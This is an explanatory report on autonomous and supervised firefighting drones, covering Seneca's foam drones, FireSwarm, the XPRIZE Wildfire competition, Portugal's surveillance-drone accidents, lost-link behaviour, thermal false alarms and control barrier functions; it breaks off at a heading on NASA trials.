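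Flying without a pilot on board also removes the person best placed to take over, so the missing figures on takeovers matter most here. Suppose the safety pilots had to step in once during the 24 hours in California, and that one in ten such problems would have caused a crash without them. A pilotless version would then crash once every 240 hours, more than 100 times as often as the Interior Department's crewed aircraft have accidents. The crashes would kill no pilots, but a fire agency would soon lose its helicopters, and a Black Hawk full of fuel could kill firefighters below or start another fire.

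## Drone teams that attack new fires

Seneca, a California startup, builds drones that carry much less water than a Black Hawk helicopter but may reach a fire within minutes, when a little foam could still stop it. It sells them in teams of five. The Aspen Fire Protection District in Colorado became the first customer in February 2026, and San Bernardino County, California, announced an order that October. As of November 2026, Seneca's drones had worked only on prescribed burns in California, with help from company staff, according to NPR's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026).

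### How much five drones carry

The drone that NPR saw in Aspen has four large arms and measures about 10 by 12 feet. It sprays water or Class A foam, a mixture of water, air and a detergent-like concentrate that clings to vegetation and helps the water soak in.

Each drone's payload is hard to establish. The figures below come from Aspen Public Radio's *AI-powered drones are swooping in to help fight wildfires around Aspen* (2026), the helicopter magazine HeliOps, a DroneXL (2026) report on a CAL FIRE test in July, and Seneca's product page, *Strike Team*.

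| Source | Drone | Water per drone | Foam from five drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen Public Radio | Light enough to lift by hand | 12 gallons | 300 gallons |
| HeliOps | Argo-1 | About 12 gallons | 300 to 900 gallons |
| DroneXL | About 400 pounds | About 20 gallons | 500 to 1,000 gallons |
| Seneca | AX-1 | Not given | More than 500 gallons |

Seneca may have enlarged the drone. It has asked the FAA to approve a 450-pound Argo-3, which PolicyRisk's *Love of Fate Company Asks FAA to Bend Aviation Rules* (2026) describes as a modified Argo-1. It is unclear how the AX-1 relates to either model.

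Measuring the load in gallons of foam also exaggerates it, because most of the foam is air. Five drones that produce 500 gallons of foam carry only 60 to 100 gallons of water, compared with 324 in the bucket at Hesperia. Foam makes better use of each gallon of water, but not by enough to make up that difference on a fire that has already spread.

Aspen's fire chief, Jake Andersen, wants the drones to work as a relay, with one attacking the fire while another refills. If the fire is two miles away and one firefighter at the base needs five minutes to refill each drone and change its battery, that firefighter can send out 12 drones an hour. At 12 gallons each, they would deliver 144 gallons of water, less than a tenth of a large airtanker's hourly average. Seneca hopes to cut the refill to two minutes, which would roughly double the amount the drones deliver per hour but still leave it far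 below the airtanker's.

### From the alarm to the foam

HeliOps gives the fullest account of a mission, based mostly on what Seneca told the magazine:

1. A camera, a sensor or a 911 caller reports a fire, and a dispatcher or another operator sends its coordinates to the drones.
2. The drones take off from a trailer or a fire station and fly there at about 35 miles per hour. They avoid any no-fly zones that the operator has marked, such as schools or power equipment.
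3. On arrival, they search for the fire's heat.
4. The first drone descends to between 15 and 25 feet. Its software picks the exact height from the wind speed and direction, and the drone hovers and sprays at 100 pounds per square inch. The pump can throw foam more than 80 feet.
5. When the first drone is empty, the next takes its place, until all five have sprayed.
6. The drones fly home for more foam and fresh batteries.

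The drones have supervised autonomy. They steer themselves, while an operator chooses the destination, marks the no-fly zones, follows them on a tablet, and can change or abort the attack. DroneXL describes a version in which the drones launch themselves when a fire call comes through dispatch. This would be closer to full autonomy because nobody would have to approve the launch, though one operator would still be watching.

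San Bernardino County (2025) called the Argo-1 "semi-autonomous" after a demonstration that December. Training in Aspen in August 2026 was even less autonomous, with a volunteer firefighter controlling one drone while several staff members stood around an iPad. Aspen's deputy chief, Andy Fisher, joked that his 12-year-old could fly it. That ease is encouraging, but judging whether to let five drones continue will be harder than flying them.

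### The two programmes

Andersen wants to use the drones on small fires in places without roads, where a crew might take an hour or two to arrive. Seneca promised in its contract announcement, *Partnering with the Best*, that Aspen would begin using them in summer 2026. The FAA did not grant the waiver until late October, and NPR reports that the programme may start in 2027. Private donors are due to cover the cost of about $2.5 million over five years.

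The waiver lets Aspen fly up to 200 feet above the ground in Pitkin County, away from populated areas, as long as somebody can see each drone at all times. To attack a fire behind a ridge, the department needs an observer on the ridge or beyond it. If the observer has to climb for two hours, a ten-minute flight saves little time. The drones could still help on slopes visible from a road, and Aspen could post observers on high ground before a forecast lightning storm. But the waiver largely rules out the quick response to hidden, remote fires that made the drones attractive.

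San Bernardino County's order covers five drones, a towable ground station and software to coordinate the flights. Ryan (2026), in *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones*, reports that deliveries should come in the first half of 2027, with the drones in service before fire season peaks. One pilot would supervise several drones. The announcement did not specify which FAA authorisations this would require, or how the county would coordinate the drones with crewed firefighting aircraft. Those details will largely determine whether the drones can arrive early enough to be useful.

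### Ten minutes and ten square feet

Seneca claims that its drones can reach a newly detected fire in five to ten minutes, which is plausible close to the base. If launching takes one minute, a drone flying at 35 miles per hour gets a little over two miles in five minutes and about five miles in ten. At the 50 knots that Seneca now advertises, it would get nearly four miles in five minutes. HeliOps gives a maximum endurance of about 20 minutes and a round-trip range of 10 miles at 30 miles per hour. Flying that full distance would take 20 minutes, leaving almost no time to find the fire or spray it.

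San Bernardino's fire chief, Dan Munsey, has set a much more ambitious goal, which is to stop 90% of fires before they exceed 10 square feet. A round fire of that size is about three and a half feet across. If a fire spreads outward at a steady rate, its area is:

*A = π(rt)²*

Here *r* is the rate of spread in feet per minute and *t* is the time in minutes since the fire started. At 10 feet a minute, a rate that a wind-driven fire in dry grass can easily exceed, a fire passes 10 square feet in about 11 seconds and covers nearly 7,900 square feet after five minutes. To stay within 10 square feet for five minutes, it has to spread at less than about four inches a minute. A fire smouldering in a lightning-struck tree on damp ground might spread that slowly. The five minutes start at detection, when the fire has already been growing.

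Drones that arrive in five minutes can meet Munsey's 10-square-foot goal only if the fire spreads slowly. They might still reach the 90% target if most fires are slow, but crews would probably have caught most of those anyway. In a quotation on Seneca's website, Munsey describes a goal of 100 square feet, which would allow a spread of about a foot a minute. Stuart Landesberg, Seneca's chief executive, told HeliOps that the company designed the system for the riskiest 5% of fires, which start in light, fast-burning vegetation. For those fires, the aim is to stop the fire from advancing until crews arrive, which makes more sense but is a very different goal from keeping it to 10 square feet.

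No published results support either aim. Landesberg says Seneca's tests show the foam is enough to knock down a fire in the riskiest 5%, but the HeliOps article includes no measurements from those tests. Ryan notes that the county has released no operational results. Joe Stutler, who has nearly 60 years' experience as a firefighter and no connection to Seneca or Aspen, would gladly try the drones but told NPR, "I haven't seen any results".

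A season or two in Aspen is unlikely to show whether the drones prevent large fires. If 3% of new fires escaped without drones and 1.5% escaped with them, it would take about 1,500 fires in each group to detect the difference reliably. Fire departments could learn more quickly by recording how long the first foam took to arrive, how big the fire was then, and how often it flared up again before a crew got there.

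Exposure also depends most on how many fires escape. Jack Worden, who leads CAL FIRE's work with Seneca, wants to take some of the load off crews who attack small fires with backpack pumps and hand tools. Stutler points out that he would still have to send people to the fire. Suppose four firefighters would each spend eight hours on a remote lightning fire, and foam saves each of them two hours, or eight person-hours in total. A fire that escapes and occupies 200 people for five 12-hour shifts takes 12,000 person-hours. If the drones stopped one extra escape in every thousand fires, they would reduce exposure more than by shortening every visit.

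### One person watching five drones

Someone supervising one drone can watch its video all the time. With five, each drone gets a fifth of that attention at most, so the operator depends on the software to raise an alarm. Researchers have a simple formula, called fan-out, for the number of robots that one person can manage:

*N = 1 + NT/IT*

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can safely work without attention, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to deal with it. If each drone can work unattended for two minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one person can manage five drones.

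This estimate is too optimistic, because drones also have to wait while the operator helps another drone or fails to notice a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these waits to a simulation, and the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the operator only had to deal with exceptions, the number fell by 36%, which would reduce five drones to about three.

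Seneca's FAA exemption currently allows one pilot to fly up to three drones in sight, with help from a visual observer. In 2026 the company asked to fly five, out of sight and without the observer, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association, or NAAA (2026). The NAAA, which represents crewed crop-spraying operators, opposed the request. The usual limit for public agencies is stricter. An FAA flight certificate on the National Interagency Fire Center's website allows one drone per pilot unless a special provision allows more.

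Farm spraying is the main precedent for flying several heavy drones. Hylio (2024) sought permission for one pilot to fly three drones of up to 165 pounds each at night without an observer, and the NAAA reports that flying three drones per pilot without an observer has since become standard in farm-spraying exemptions. But a field is much easier to supervise than a fire, because the pilot knows the route in advance and neither the target nor the people around it should be moving much.

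Suppose each drone needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. Going from three drones to five then nearly triples the share of time when at least two need help at once, from 2.8% to 8.1%. In practice, problems are likely to cluster, because one gust, patch of smoke or approaching helicopter can affect the whole team.

Suppose two of the five drones raise alarms at the same moment:

- Drone A is on its way home with a weak battery and needs a new landing place within 90 seconds.
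- Drone B is spraying when its receiver picks up a helicopter two nautical miles away, flying toward it at 100 knots. The helicopter will arrive in 72 seconds, and the drone needs 20 seconds to move clear, so the operator has 52 seconds to send the command.

Each problem takes the operator 30 seconds to understand and fix, and nobody is watching the other three drones during that minute. If the operator starts with B, both drones get their commands in time, at 30 and 60 seconds. If the operator starts with A, perhaps because its alarm is at the top of the screen, B gets its command at 60 seconds, eight seconds too late.

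Good software would put the helicopter alarm first and move drone B out of the way even if nobody answered. Drone A is harder to automate, because the nearest flat ground might be a road full of firefighters. A button that recalls the whole team would help if all five drones were at risk of hitting the helicopter, but it wouldn't help a drone without enough battery to get home.

### FireSwarm's heavier drone

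FireSwarm, a company in British Columbia, plans to use larger drones with buckets. Its chosen aircraft, the Swedish-built Thunder Wasp GT, is a quadcopter with a turbine engine. The American Society of Civil Engineers reported in 2025 that it can lift 880 pounds, cruise at 48 knots and fly for 60 to 90 minutes before refuelling. FireSwarm's software plans where the drone will fill its bucket and drop the water.

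The drone could lift 880 pounds, or about 105 gallons of water less the weight of the bucket. Five Seneca drones carry roughly the same amount, so one operator could deliver that load while watching one aircraft instead of five. The drone also doesn't have to return to base after every drop. However, the bucket can swing, the drone may fill up at the same lakes as crewed helicopters, and a collision with an aircraft this heavy would be much worse.

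Alex Deslauriers, FireSwarm's chief executive, thinks the drones could help when darkness or bad weather makes it unsafe for people to fly. Strategic Natural Resource Group, which supplies fire crews in western Canada and partners with FireSwarm, says many human-caused fires start in the evening or early night. Its chief executive, Domenico Iannidinardo, does not expect drones to handle the last stages of mop-up or declare a fire out.

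### The XPRIZE Wildfire competition

FireSwarm also reached the finals of XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million competition that began in 2023, according to FireSwarm Solutions' *Team FireSwarm Advances as One of Five Finalists In Autonomous Track* (2026). The original brief for the autonomous track gave teams ten minutes to find and put out a high-risk fire within 1,000 square kilometres, while leaving decoy fires alone. Without decoys, a drone that sprayed every heat source it found could have done well, even though it would be a danger to campers.

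The area is also hard to cover. A circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of nearly 18 kilometres. A drone at the centre would have to leave at once and average 58 knots to reach the edge in ten minutes, which is too fast for Seneca's or FireSwarm's drone. A team would need several bases or faster aircraft. Some teams tried to detect fires sooner. One from Valley Christian High School linked a network of sensors to heavy-lift drones, according to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*.

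XPRIZE held the finals over two weeks in June 2026 near Nenana, Alaska. The teams' systems had to detect, locate and suppress fires without human intervention, and XPRIZE assessed their speed, accuracy, autonomy and effectiveness. FireSwarm's February release mentioned five finalists, but the University of Sheffield, a member of one team, says four reached the finals.

In September, XPRIZE (2026) awarded $4.55 million across the autonomous track and a separate one for detecting fires from space. A drone swarm from the University of Bristol won $500,000, according to *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response* (Attwood, 2026). The grand prize on offer was $3.5 million, so the Bristol award doesn't establish that the swarm completed the whole task. The competition's director, Andrea Santy, said in a release posted by MyRadar (2026) that the teams had helped identify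 "where continued innovation is needed". The number of decoys each system attacked would be more informative to a fire department than the prize money.

### Arriving before the crewed aircraft

Early attack could also avoid collisions. If drones reach a fire in ten minutes and the first helicopter takes half an hour, the drones might finish and leave before it arrives. If they put the fire out, dispatch can cancel the helicopter, which removes both the collision risk and the crew's exposure.

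This could work well in Aspen, where the fire department has no aircraft and has to call them in from other agencies, according to DroneXL. Suppose five drones launch one minute after the alarm, fly seven minutes to the fire and spray one after another for two minutes each. The last drone would finish at minute 18 and be home at minute 25, five minutes before a helicopter that arrives at minute 30.

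A second round removes the time gap between the drones and the helicopter. The first drone gets home at minute 17, spends five minutes refilling and is back over the fire at minute 29, one minute before the helicopter arrives. Drones are most likely to need a second round when the first has failed and the fire is growing, which is also when crewed aircraft are most likely to come.

Crewed aircraft may also arrive sooner than half an hour after the alarm. The Aspen Times' *Aspen/Pitkin County Airport to support wildfire plane refuels* reports an agreement that lets single-engine airtankers refill at Aspen's airport instead of flying to Rifle, Grand Junction or the Front Range. This is good for firefighting, but it shortens the time the drones can fly alone. Other aircraft may already be in the area, such as medical helicopters or police helicopters like the one hit near Encino.

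Firefighting helicopters and single-engine airtankers work as low as Seneca's drones. HeliOps says the drones fly low enough to stay clear of air traffic, which may be true of airliners. The NAAA objects that crop-spraying planes also fly as low as the drones. It also objects to Seneca's plan to rely on ADS-B In, which picks up only aircraft that are broadcasting their positions.

Flying at night could keep drones and crewed aircraft apart for longer than arriving early would. Where an agency's crewed aircraft stop flying at dusk, drones could operate over a fire with little other traffic until morning, but they would still share the airspace in places where Firehawk helicopters fly at night.

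When crewed aircraft are on the way, somebody has to recall the drones or give them a separate place to work. A recall that starts when the first pilot radios in at 12 nautical miles is too late. A helicopter at 100 knots covers that distance in about seven minutes, and an airtanker at 235 knots in about three. A drone five miles from its base needs more than eight minutes to fly home at 35 miles per hour. The pilot would have to wait outside the fire area, which would delay the water drop.

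Dispatch should warn the drone operator as soon as it sends an aircraft, and the operator should stop launching drones that can't get back before it arrives. If the drones are still needed, the operator has to get clearance from the air tactical supervisor, like any other drone pilot at a fire. A recall isn't finished until the supervisor hears that all five drones have landed, because one missing drone could keep every helicopter away.

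## Crashes, lost links and mistaken decisions

A drone can get out of control over a fire because the aircraft breaks, because it loses its radio link or track of its position, or because its software makes a bad decision even though it is working as designed. Breakages are the easiest to document. The surveillance drones that the Portuguese Air Force bought for wildfires in 2020 have had at least eight reported accidents.

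### Portugal's surveillance drones

Portugal bought the drones in a hurry. In May 2020 the government authorised the Air Force to spend up to €4.5 million on them and wanted them available by 1 July, before the worst of the fire season. The Air Force invited three companies to bid within seven days. Only UAVision made an offer, according to an article on Agroportal, a farming news site that republishes Portuguese press reports. Força Aérea's *Drones adquiridos para vigilância aérea e deteção de fogos* (2020) puts the fleet at 12 drones. Half take off conventionally and half can take off vertically, according to Força Aérea's *Capacidade de Vigilância Aérea* (2020).

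The drone, the Ogassa, looks like a small plane. It has a wingspan of 4.2 metres, weighs 40 kilograms and can fly for up to nine hours. The news agency Lusa watched a flight and reported, on Agroportal, that the drone took off automatically. A remote pilot then flew it from a ground control station while a second person ran the cameras. Because people were flying these drones, the accidents are mainly evidence about hardware.

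| Date | Place | What happened | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2020 | Torrão | Forced landing half an hour after takeoff | Engine came uncoupled from the propeller |
| Autumn 2020 | Near Odivelas | Vertical take-off model fell on farmland | None |
| One more in 2020, one more in 2021 | Not given | Crash or forced landing | None |
| 11 August 2021 | Beja | Structural damage while coming in to land | A malfunction, not described |
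| June 2022 (two) | Beja and Castelo Branco | Crash or forced landing | None |
| 26 July 2026 | An olive grove | Fell while monitoring for fires | Technical fault suspected |

The newspaper *Diário de Notícias* reported seven accidents by mid-2022, in an article posted on Agroportal. The military had not announced the two accidents in June 2022, and neither it nor UAVision would tell the newspaper whether people or equipment were to blame. Pplware's *Força Aérea* (2026) describes the latest crash, which hurt nobody.

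Only the first accident has a clear official explanation. The drone left Beja at 11:10 and came down at 11:40, after its crew had steered it to an isolated area (Força Aérea, 2020). The Air Force also stopped flying the drones from its other two bases. Five days later, it announced that investigators had found the mechanical fault, that it had carried out their recommendations, and that flights had resumed (Força Aérea, 2020).

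After the August 2021 accident, the pause was even shorter. Agroportal reported that the drone came down on a Wednesday and the military cleared the others to fly again that Saturday because, according to a preliminary report, the malfunction was unlikely to recur. The decision may have been right, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what broke. There was pressure to resume quickly, since civil protection officials had put five districts on orange alert for fire that weekend.

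People on the ground may also have to search for a crashed drone. After the crash near Odivelas, eighteen firefighters and police officers in seven vehicles went to look for the drone, according to a *Jornal de Notícias* report on Agroportal, and Air Force personnel eventually found it further north than expected.

Counting only crashes understates how much breakdowns affected the programme. *Diário de Notícias* reported that in July 2022 five drones were out of service because of accidents and four because of unexpected faults, leaving three in service. The year before, the fleet made only 138 of its 279 planned flights and flew about a third of its planned hours.

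When drones are grounded, crewed aircraft may have to take over their patrols, which brings back some of the exposure the drones were meant to remove. After the 2020 accident, the Air Force said it would use crewed aircraft for the patrols, according to Agroportal, and in 2021 it had to offer a P-3 Orion, a large maritime patrol plane. The civil protection authority played down the loss in 2020, saying in a statement carried by Agroportal that it had two planes and two helicopters of its own for the job and had suffered no "handicap". If so, the drones can't have been replacing much crewed flying in their first season.

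### When the aircraft breaks

An engine failure is much less dangerous in a drone with wings than in a quadcopter. At Torrão the engine no longer turned the propeller, but the crew could still steer. If a drone like this glides ten metres forward for every metre it drops, a crew that loses the engine at 500 metres has five kilometres of glide to reach an empty field. A quadcopter that loses all power at 60 metres hits the ground in about three and a half seconds, and its crew can't choose where it lands.

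A gliding Ogassa could also easily kill a firefighter. At 90 kilometres per hour, it has about 12,500 joules of kinetic energy, more than 20 times as much as the camera drone that hit the Super Scooper.

Fires also make flying harder. Air at 40°C is about 8% thinner than air at 15°C, so a rotor turning at the same speed produces about 8% less lift, and motors and batteries cool more slowly. Rising air above the flames can overpower a working drone. A quadcopter that can descend at 5 metres per second will still rise in an updraft of 10 metres per second. Pplware mentions heat, turbulence and long flights as strains on surveillance drones, but nobody had established that any of them caused the crash in the olive grove.

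A crashed drone can start a new fire. In March 2018, a drone came down and caught fire in Arizona's Coconino National Forest, and the fire burned about 335 acres. In June 2021, an Amazon delivery drone lost a motor during a test near Pendleton, Oregon, and fell. Its battery burned, and the fire spread to about 25 acres. Neither was a firefighting drone, but many of the drones that agencies fly have the same kind of lithium battery. If a crash crushes the battery, it can short-circuit and heat up until it burns. The Ogassa's engine uses 1.5 litres of fuel an hour, according to Agroportal, so a nine-hour flight needs at least 13 litres on board.

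A drone that crashes across the fireline could ignite unburnt vegetation behind a crew that is watching the main fire in front of it, whereas another small fire inside the burnt area does little harm. Drone crews should therefore consider what is under a planned route as well as other aircraft nearby.

### A lost link, second by second

A drone that loses its link usually still works and knows where it is. Suppose a quadcopter is mapping a slope from 60 metres up (about 200 feet), one kilometre from its launch site, at 10 metres per second. Settings differ between models, but a typical sequence might go like this:

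1. **0 seconds.** The drone passes behind a ridge, which blocks the radio signal. It carries on along its planned line.
2. **3 seconds.** Having received nothing for three seconds, the software declares a lost link. The drone has flown another 30 metres. It brakes and hovers, in case the signal comes back. The pilot sees a frozen picture and may take it for an ordinary glitch.
3. **10 seconds.** The drone starts climbing to 100 metres, a height that the pilot chose before takeoff to clear the trees and the ridge. By now the pilot should be warning the air tactical supervisor.
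4. **20 seconds.** The drone reaches 100 metres and heads for its launch site.
5. **120 seconds.** It arrives above the launch site and begins to descend at 3 metres per second.
6. **153 seconds.** It lands, and the pilot can tell the supervisor that it is down.

In those 153 seconds, a helicopter flying at 100 knots covers more than four nautical miles. The supervisor therefore has to warn pilots who were miles from the drone when the link dropped. The climb protects the drone from trees but takes it to about 330 feet, in the middle of the layer where helicopters work.

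Now suppose that, at the ten-second mark, a helicopter is 40 seconds away and flying at 330 feet along the valley between the drone and its launch site. The drone's software could respond in four ways:

| Response | What the drone does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | Climbs to the helicopter's height and crosses the valley | Collision |
| Hover | Stays at 200 feet, where the pilot last saw it | Someone sends the helicopter through that spot, or the battery runs out |
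| Land at once | Reaches the ground in 20 seconds | The ground is dry, burning or occupied |
| Continue | Keeps flying its mapping lines | Nobody can stop or redirect it |

Returning home, the usual response for American fire drones, is the worst choice in this example, because when the helicopter arrives the drone is at the same height and 300 metres into its flight home. Landing gets the drone out of the air fastest, 20 seconds before the helicopter arrives. But the pilot can't confirm that the drone has landed, because the link is still down, so the supervisor may still have to keep helicopters away. Landing also risks starting a fire.

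Hovering is probably best here for the first minute or so, because the supervisor knows roughly where the drone is and can send the helicopter around it, and the link may return. The drone can hover only while its battery lasts, and a fixed-wing drone would have to circle instead. Continuing makes some sense for a mapping drone that has a block of airspace to itself, because its path is predictable, but none for a drone that is dropping incendiaries.

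The drone's response to a lost link matters less if the supervisor knows it in advance. When asking for clearance to launch, the pilot could also give the height and route of the return flight, and the supervisor could keep that route clear or ask for a different one. The software could also make the drone hover for a minute before it sets off, which would give people time to move the helicopter.

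All of this requires the drone to have an accurate position. If satellite navigation fails too, the drone may still hold its height by measuring air pressure, but it drifts with the wind. An 8-metre-per-second wind carries it nearly 500 metres in a minute. A drone with accurate navigation can still return to the wrong place, for example if the crew has moved since the drone recorded the launch site.

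### When the software misreads the fire

A drone with a sound airframe, a good link and an exact position may still attack the wrong target. An infrared camera can easily detect heat, but determining whether the heat comes from a fire is much harder.

Suppose each pixel covers one square metre of ground at 27°C, and a small fire at 600°C fills 1% of one pixel. The camera measures the average radiation across that pixel. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, typical for thermal cameras, the pixel looks like ground at about 43°C, according to Planck's law of heat radiation. A rock in the summer sun can be hotter than that. Software that ignores everything below 60°C therefore misses the fire, while software that reports everything above 40°C raises many false alarms over hot rocks.

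A second camera working at 4 micrometres helps because very hot objects stand out much more at that wavelength. The same pixel then looks like ground at about 140°C, while a rock at 43°C gives about the same reading on both cameras, so the software can tell them apart by comparing the two readings. Reflected sunlight can still distort the second camera's readings during the day.

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms, because hot rocks and roofs are much more common than new fires. Suppose it recognises 95% of fires and mistakes only 1% of other warm objects for fire. On a hillside with one fire and 500 warm objects, it will report five false fires on average and usually the real one, so only about one alarm in six is correct. A person checking each alarm could quickly tell which were real, but a fully autonomous drone might empty its tank on a false one.

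The consequences of a mistake depend on the drone's job. A drone that mistakes a warm roof for fire and sprays it wastes a few gallons. If a drone misses a smouldering stump during mop-up, the crew could wrongly believe the fire's edge is safe. An ignition drone that mistakes unburnt vegetation for burnt ground could misidentify the crew's escape route.

Smoke can also make a drone measure its own movement incorrectly. Many drones use a downward-facing camera to measure their speed over the ground. If drifting smoke hides the ground, the software may track the smoke instead and register movement when the drone is still. The drone then flies along with the smoke to correct for this false reading. In smoke moving at 5 metres per second, it would be 50 metres out of position after ten seconds while reporting that it was holding still. Comparing the camera's readings with satellite navigation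 should reveal the error, provided the satellite signal is good.

A watching operator can catch some of these mistakes, but only if they notice them in time. The same is true of a pilot taking over the Black Hawk.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers would like some limits to hold whatever the rest of the software decides. One way to enforce them is a control barrier function. It starts with a number, *h(x)*, that the software calculates from the drone's current state *x*, such as its position or battery charge. The state is safe whenever:

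*h(x) ≥ 0*

The software then rejects any command that would break a second condition:

*dh/dt ≥ −αh*

Here *dh/dt* is how fast *h* is changing, and *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from danger, *h* is large and the drone may approach the limit quickly. The permitted rate of approach shrinks as *h* does. At *h* = 0 the condition becomes *dh/dt* ≥ 0, so the drone may stay at the limit or back away but may not cross it. If the condition always holds, *h* can never fall below *h(0)e^(−αt)*, so it stays positive if it starts positive.

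Take two drones that must stay at least 20 metres apart. If *d* is the distance between them in metres, then *h = d − 20*. With *α* set at 0.5 per second, the fastest they may approach each other is 0.5 × (*d* − 20) metres per second:

| Distance apart | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|
| 60 metres | 20 metres per second |
| 40 metres | 10 metres per second |
| 30 metres | 5 metres per second |
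| 22 metres | 1 metre per second |
| 20 metres | 0 |

If the drones start 60 metres apart and always approach at the fastest permitted speed, they are about 35 metres apart after two seconds and 22 metres apart after six, and they never get as close as 20 metres.

The proof assumes that the drones can slow down as quickly as the table requires. From 60 metres, they must at first reduce their approach speed by 10 metres per second every second, or by 5 each if they share the braking equally. If they can't brake that hard, the designer has to choose a smaller *α*, which makes them slow down earlier.

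A fast helicopter is a harder case. Suppose the required distance is 150 metres, *α* is 0.1 per second, and the helicopter flies straight at a drone at 51 metres per second. If the drone flees directly away at 15 metres per second, the gap still closes at 36 metres per second, which the rule permits only while the two are more than 510 metres apart. Closer than that, the drone cannot satisfy the rule by fleeing. Because it cannot outrun the helicopter, it needs early warning and a way out of the helicopter's path, which detect and avoid is meant to provide.

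Another common approach is to train software by trial and error and penalise it for unsafe behaviour. Chandra and Ng (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response*, trained simulated drones to patrol around fires this way. The drones earned points for exploring and keeping a good distance from the flames, and lost points for getting too close. A collision ended the flight. The success rate fell to between 0 and 20% around the 200th practice flight, then rose to nearly 100% from the 400th to the 1,000th.

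That shows learning, but a penalty only discourages collisions, whereas a barrier function prevents them as long as its assumptions hold. Even after 600 flights without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate would be one in 200 flights. The results also come from a single training run, and the simulation gave the drones the locations of visible fires, so they could not mistake hot rocks for fire.

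### A drone team with built-in limits

Niu and Notomista (2026) applied barrier functions to a team of firefighting quadcopters in *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs*. The software repeatedly solves for the movement and water flow that make progress against the fire with the least effort. The solution may fall short on progress if necessary, but it must always satisfy two barrier conditions.

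One condition keeps the drones out of any area hotter than a set temperature. Because a drone never knows its position exactly, the software represents it as a cloud of possible positions and limits how much of that cloud may overlap the hot area. The other condition keeps enough charge in the battery to get home:

*h = E − E_min − P*

*E* is the remaining charge, *E_min* is a reserve, and *P* is the energy the drone needs to reach the charger along a safe path. As the drone flies farther from the charger, *P* rises and *E* falls. Both changes reduce *h*, and eventually the drone has to turn back.

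One study compared a central computer that controls the team with a version in which each drone decides for itself from what it and its neighbours can sense. The researchers ran 100 simulations with random errors in position and movement, and tried teams of two to ten drones on a four-metre square with three small fires. Both versions kept every drone out of the hot area and sufficiently charged in every run.

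The drones that decided for themselves did better in nearly all cases. They moved toward the fire sooner and caught small new hot spots that the central computer left for later, though they used more water and battery. They also scaled better. With ten drones, the central computer took 0.26 seconds per decision, which is too slow because a drone typically needs a new one about every 0.1 seconds.

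Niu and Notomista then flew four real quadcopters in a cage 3.5 metres across, with a simulated fire. The drones nearly halved the fire's peak area and had put out the original fires by 85 seconds. But one drone that needed to recharge broke its energy limit because two others were blocking its way to the charger and it had to avoid hitting them.

This small failure matters more than the successful simulations because the energy rule required the drone to return home when collision avoidance prohibited it. The published barrier conditions cover heat and energy but not collisions between drones, so their guarantee apparently did not account for this conflict. Niu and Notomista suggest flying the drones at different heights outdoors. That would work over a forest with no other aircraft, but a supervisor may have little height to spare where helicopters are working.

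The guarantee also needs several other things to be true:

- **The temperature map is right.** If smoke hides a hot area, the drone can fly into it while satisfying every condition. The rules don't check whether a target is really a fire, either.
- **The radio works.** The drones share their local maps only with neighbours, but all of them must receive the boundaries of the hot area. A drone that loses its link may plan its way home through a fire it doesn't know about.
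- **The drones fly as the model predicts.** The model assumes random errors of a known size and a known rate of battery use. A strong headwind on the way home could make *P* much too small.
- **The fire moves slowly compared with the drones.** The published formula for how quickly the heat condition changes includes the drones' movement but has no term for the movement of the hot area itself.

Barrier functions are still useful because they replace a vague claim of safety with specific assumptions that engineers can test one at a time. A sensible next test would be an outdoor flight in wind during which someone deliberately cuts the radio link.

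### Why failure rates are hard to find

Calculating a failure rate requires counts of failures and flying hours for the same drones over the same period. Portugal has published enough data for a rough estimate. Its drones flew 395 hours in 2020, 578 hours on forest surveillance in 2021 and, according to Agroportal, 1,200 hours in the 2022 fire season. Seven accidents in those 2,173 hours is one every 310 hours, or about 320 per 100,000 hours.

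That rate may be too high, because the drones also flew other missions. The Air Force's total since 2020 had reached 5,495 hours by late September 2023. If there were no accidents after June 2022, the rate falls to about 130 per 100,000 hours. But two accidents in 2022 became public only because a newspaper discovered them, so there may well have been others.

Both figures are far above the U.S. Interior Department's rate of 3.58 for crewed aircraft, but the Portuguese figures include forced landings that might not count as accidents in the American ones. A drone accident is also less likely to kill anyone than a crewed aircraft accident.

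The accident rate appears to fall, from 7.6 per 1,000 hours in 2020 to 3.5 in 2021 and 1.7 in 2022. A fall would be normal for a new aircraft as its operators find the faults. But two or three accidents a year are too few to rule out chance, and the 2022 rate counts accidents only to July but hours to October.

Even published flight hours can be ambiguous. A summary of the Portuguese armed forces' work in 2023, quoted on Agroportal, gives 857 flight hours after mentioning 204 drone missions and 327 other reconnaissance flights. It isn't clear whether the hours cover only the drone missions.

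The estimated number of accidents also depends on whether the rate is calculated per flight or per hour. Portugal's seven accidents amount to one every 74 missions, with missions lasting about four hours. The U.S. Forest Service's drones made 17,255 flights in fiscal 2024, averaging 16 minutes. They would have had about 15 accidents that year at Portugal's rate per hour, but more than 230 at its rate per flight. The rate per flight is the better guide if most failures happen during takeoff and landing, and the rate per hour is better if parts wear out in the air. The Portuguese record doesn't show which rate is better, because it rarely includes when or why a drone failed.

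American fire agencies collect reports of aviation problems in a shared system called SAFECOM. Anyone can report an event that could have led to an accident, even if nothing broke, so the system is well suited to recording lost links and flyaways. The reports are useful for learning how things go wrong, but not how often, because people don't report every event and the reports don't count flights without problems. An agency that encourages its crews to report every lost link may look less safe than one that doesn't.

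Drones could supply much of the missing information automatically, since their flight computers typically log each break in the link. Agencies would need to publish the number of flights and hours for each model and job, and how often and for how long links were lost. They would also need to record whether the drone did what its crew had programmed, how close it came to other aircraft, and whether a person had to take over. For software that picks its own targets, they would also need to count how often it reported a fire that wasn't there or missed a real one.

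The Forest Service would need about 30,000 flights in a row without a flyaway to show with 95% confidence that flyaways happen on fewer than one flight in 10,000. At its 2024 pace, it would fly that many in less than two years.

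## NASA's trials of shared airspace over fires

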